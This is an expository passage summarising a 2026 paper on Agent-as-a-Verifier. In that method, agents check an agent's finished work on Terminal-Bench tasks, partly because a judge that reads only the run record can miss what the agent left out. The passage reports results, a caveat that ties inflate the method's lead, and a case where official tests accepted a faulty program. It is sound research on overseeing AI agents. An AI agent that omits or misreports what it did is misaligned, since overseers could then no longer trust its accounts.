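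A judge that reads only the record of an agent's run can miss what the agent left out. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses agents to inspect the finished result. One agent lists the task's requirements without seeing the candidate's account of its work. Others propose checks, run them and review the evidence. If no reliable check is available for a requirement, the system reports it as unverified.

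Sun and colleagues tested this on 36 Terminal-Bench tasks, each with five recorded runs, some passing and some failing. The method picked a passing run for 30 tasks, and LLM-as-a-Verifier with the same underlying model did so for 24. The lead may be overstated, because a task counted as solved if any of the runs tied for first place had passed, and a method with a handful of possible verdicts produces more ties than one with continuous scores. In its best published setup, LLM-as-a-Verifier picked a passing run for about 28 of the 36 tasks.

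Inspecting the result can also reveal mistakes that the official tests miss, since tests are accept-or-reject scorers too and their f is seldom zero. One program for finding eigenvalues passed the benchmark's tests, but after trying 4,083 matrices, the verifier found one for which the program broke the task's stated condition.

An agent solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks when the verifier gave it feedback during its work, up from 63 without feedback, but it took about ten times as long. Sun and colleagues didn't test how well the agent could do without feedback in that much time, for example by making several attempts and choosing among them with a judge that uses less compute.
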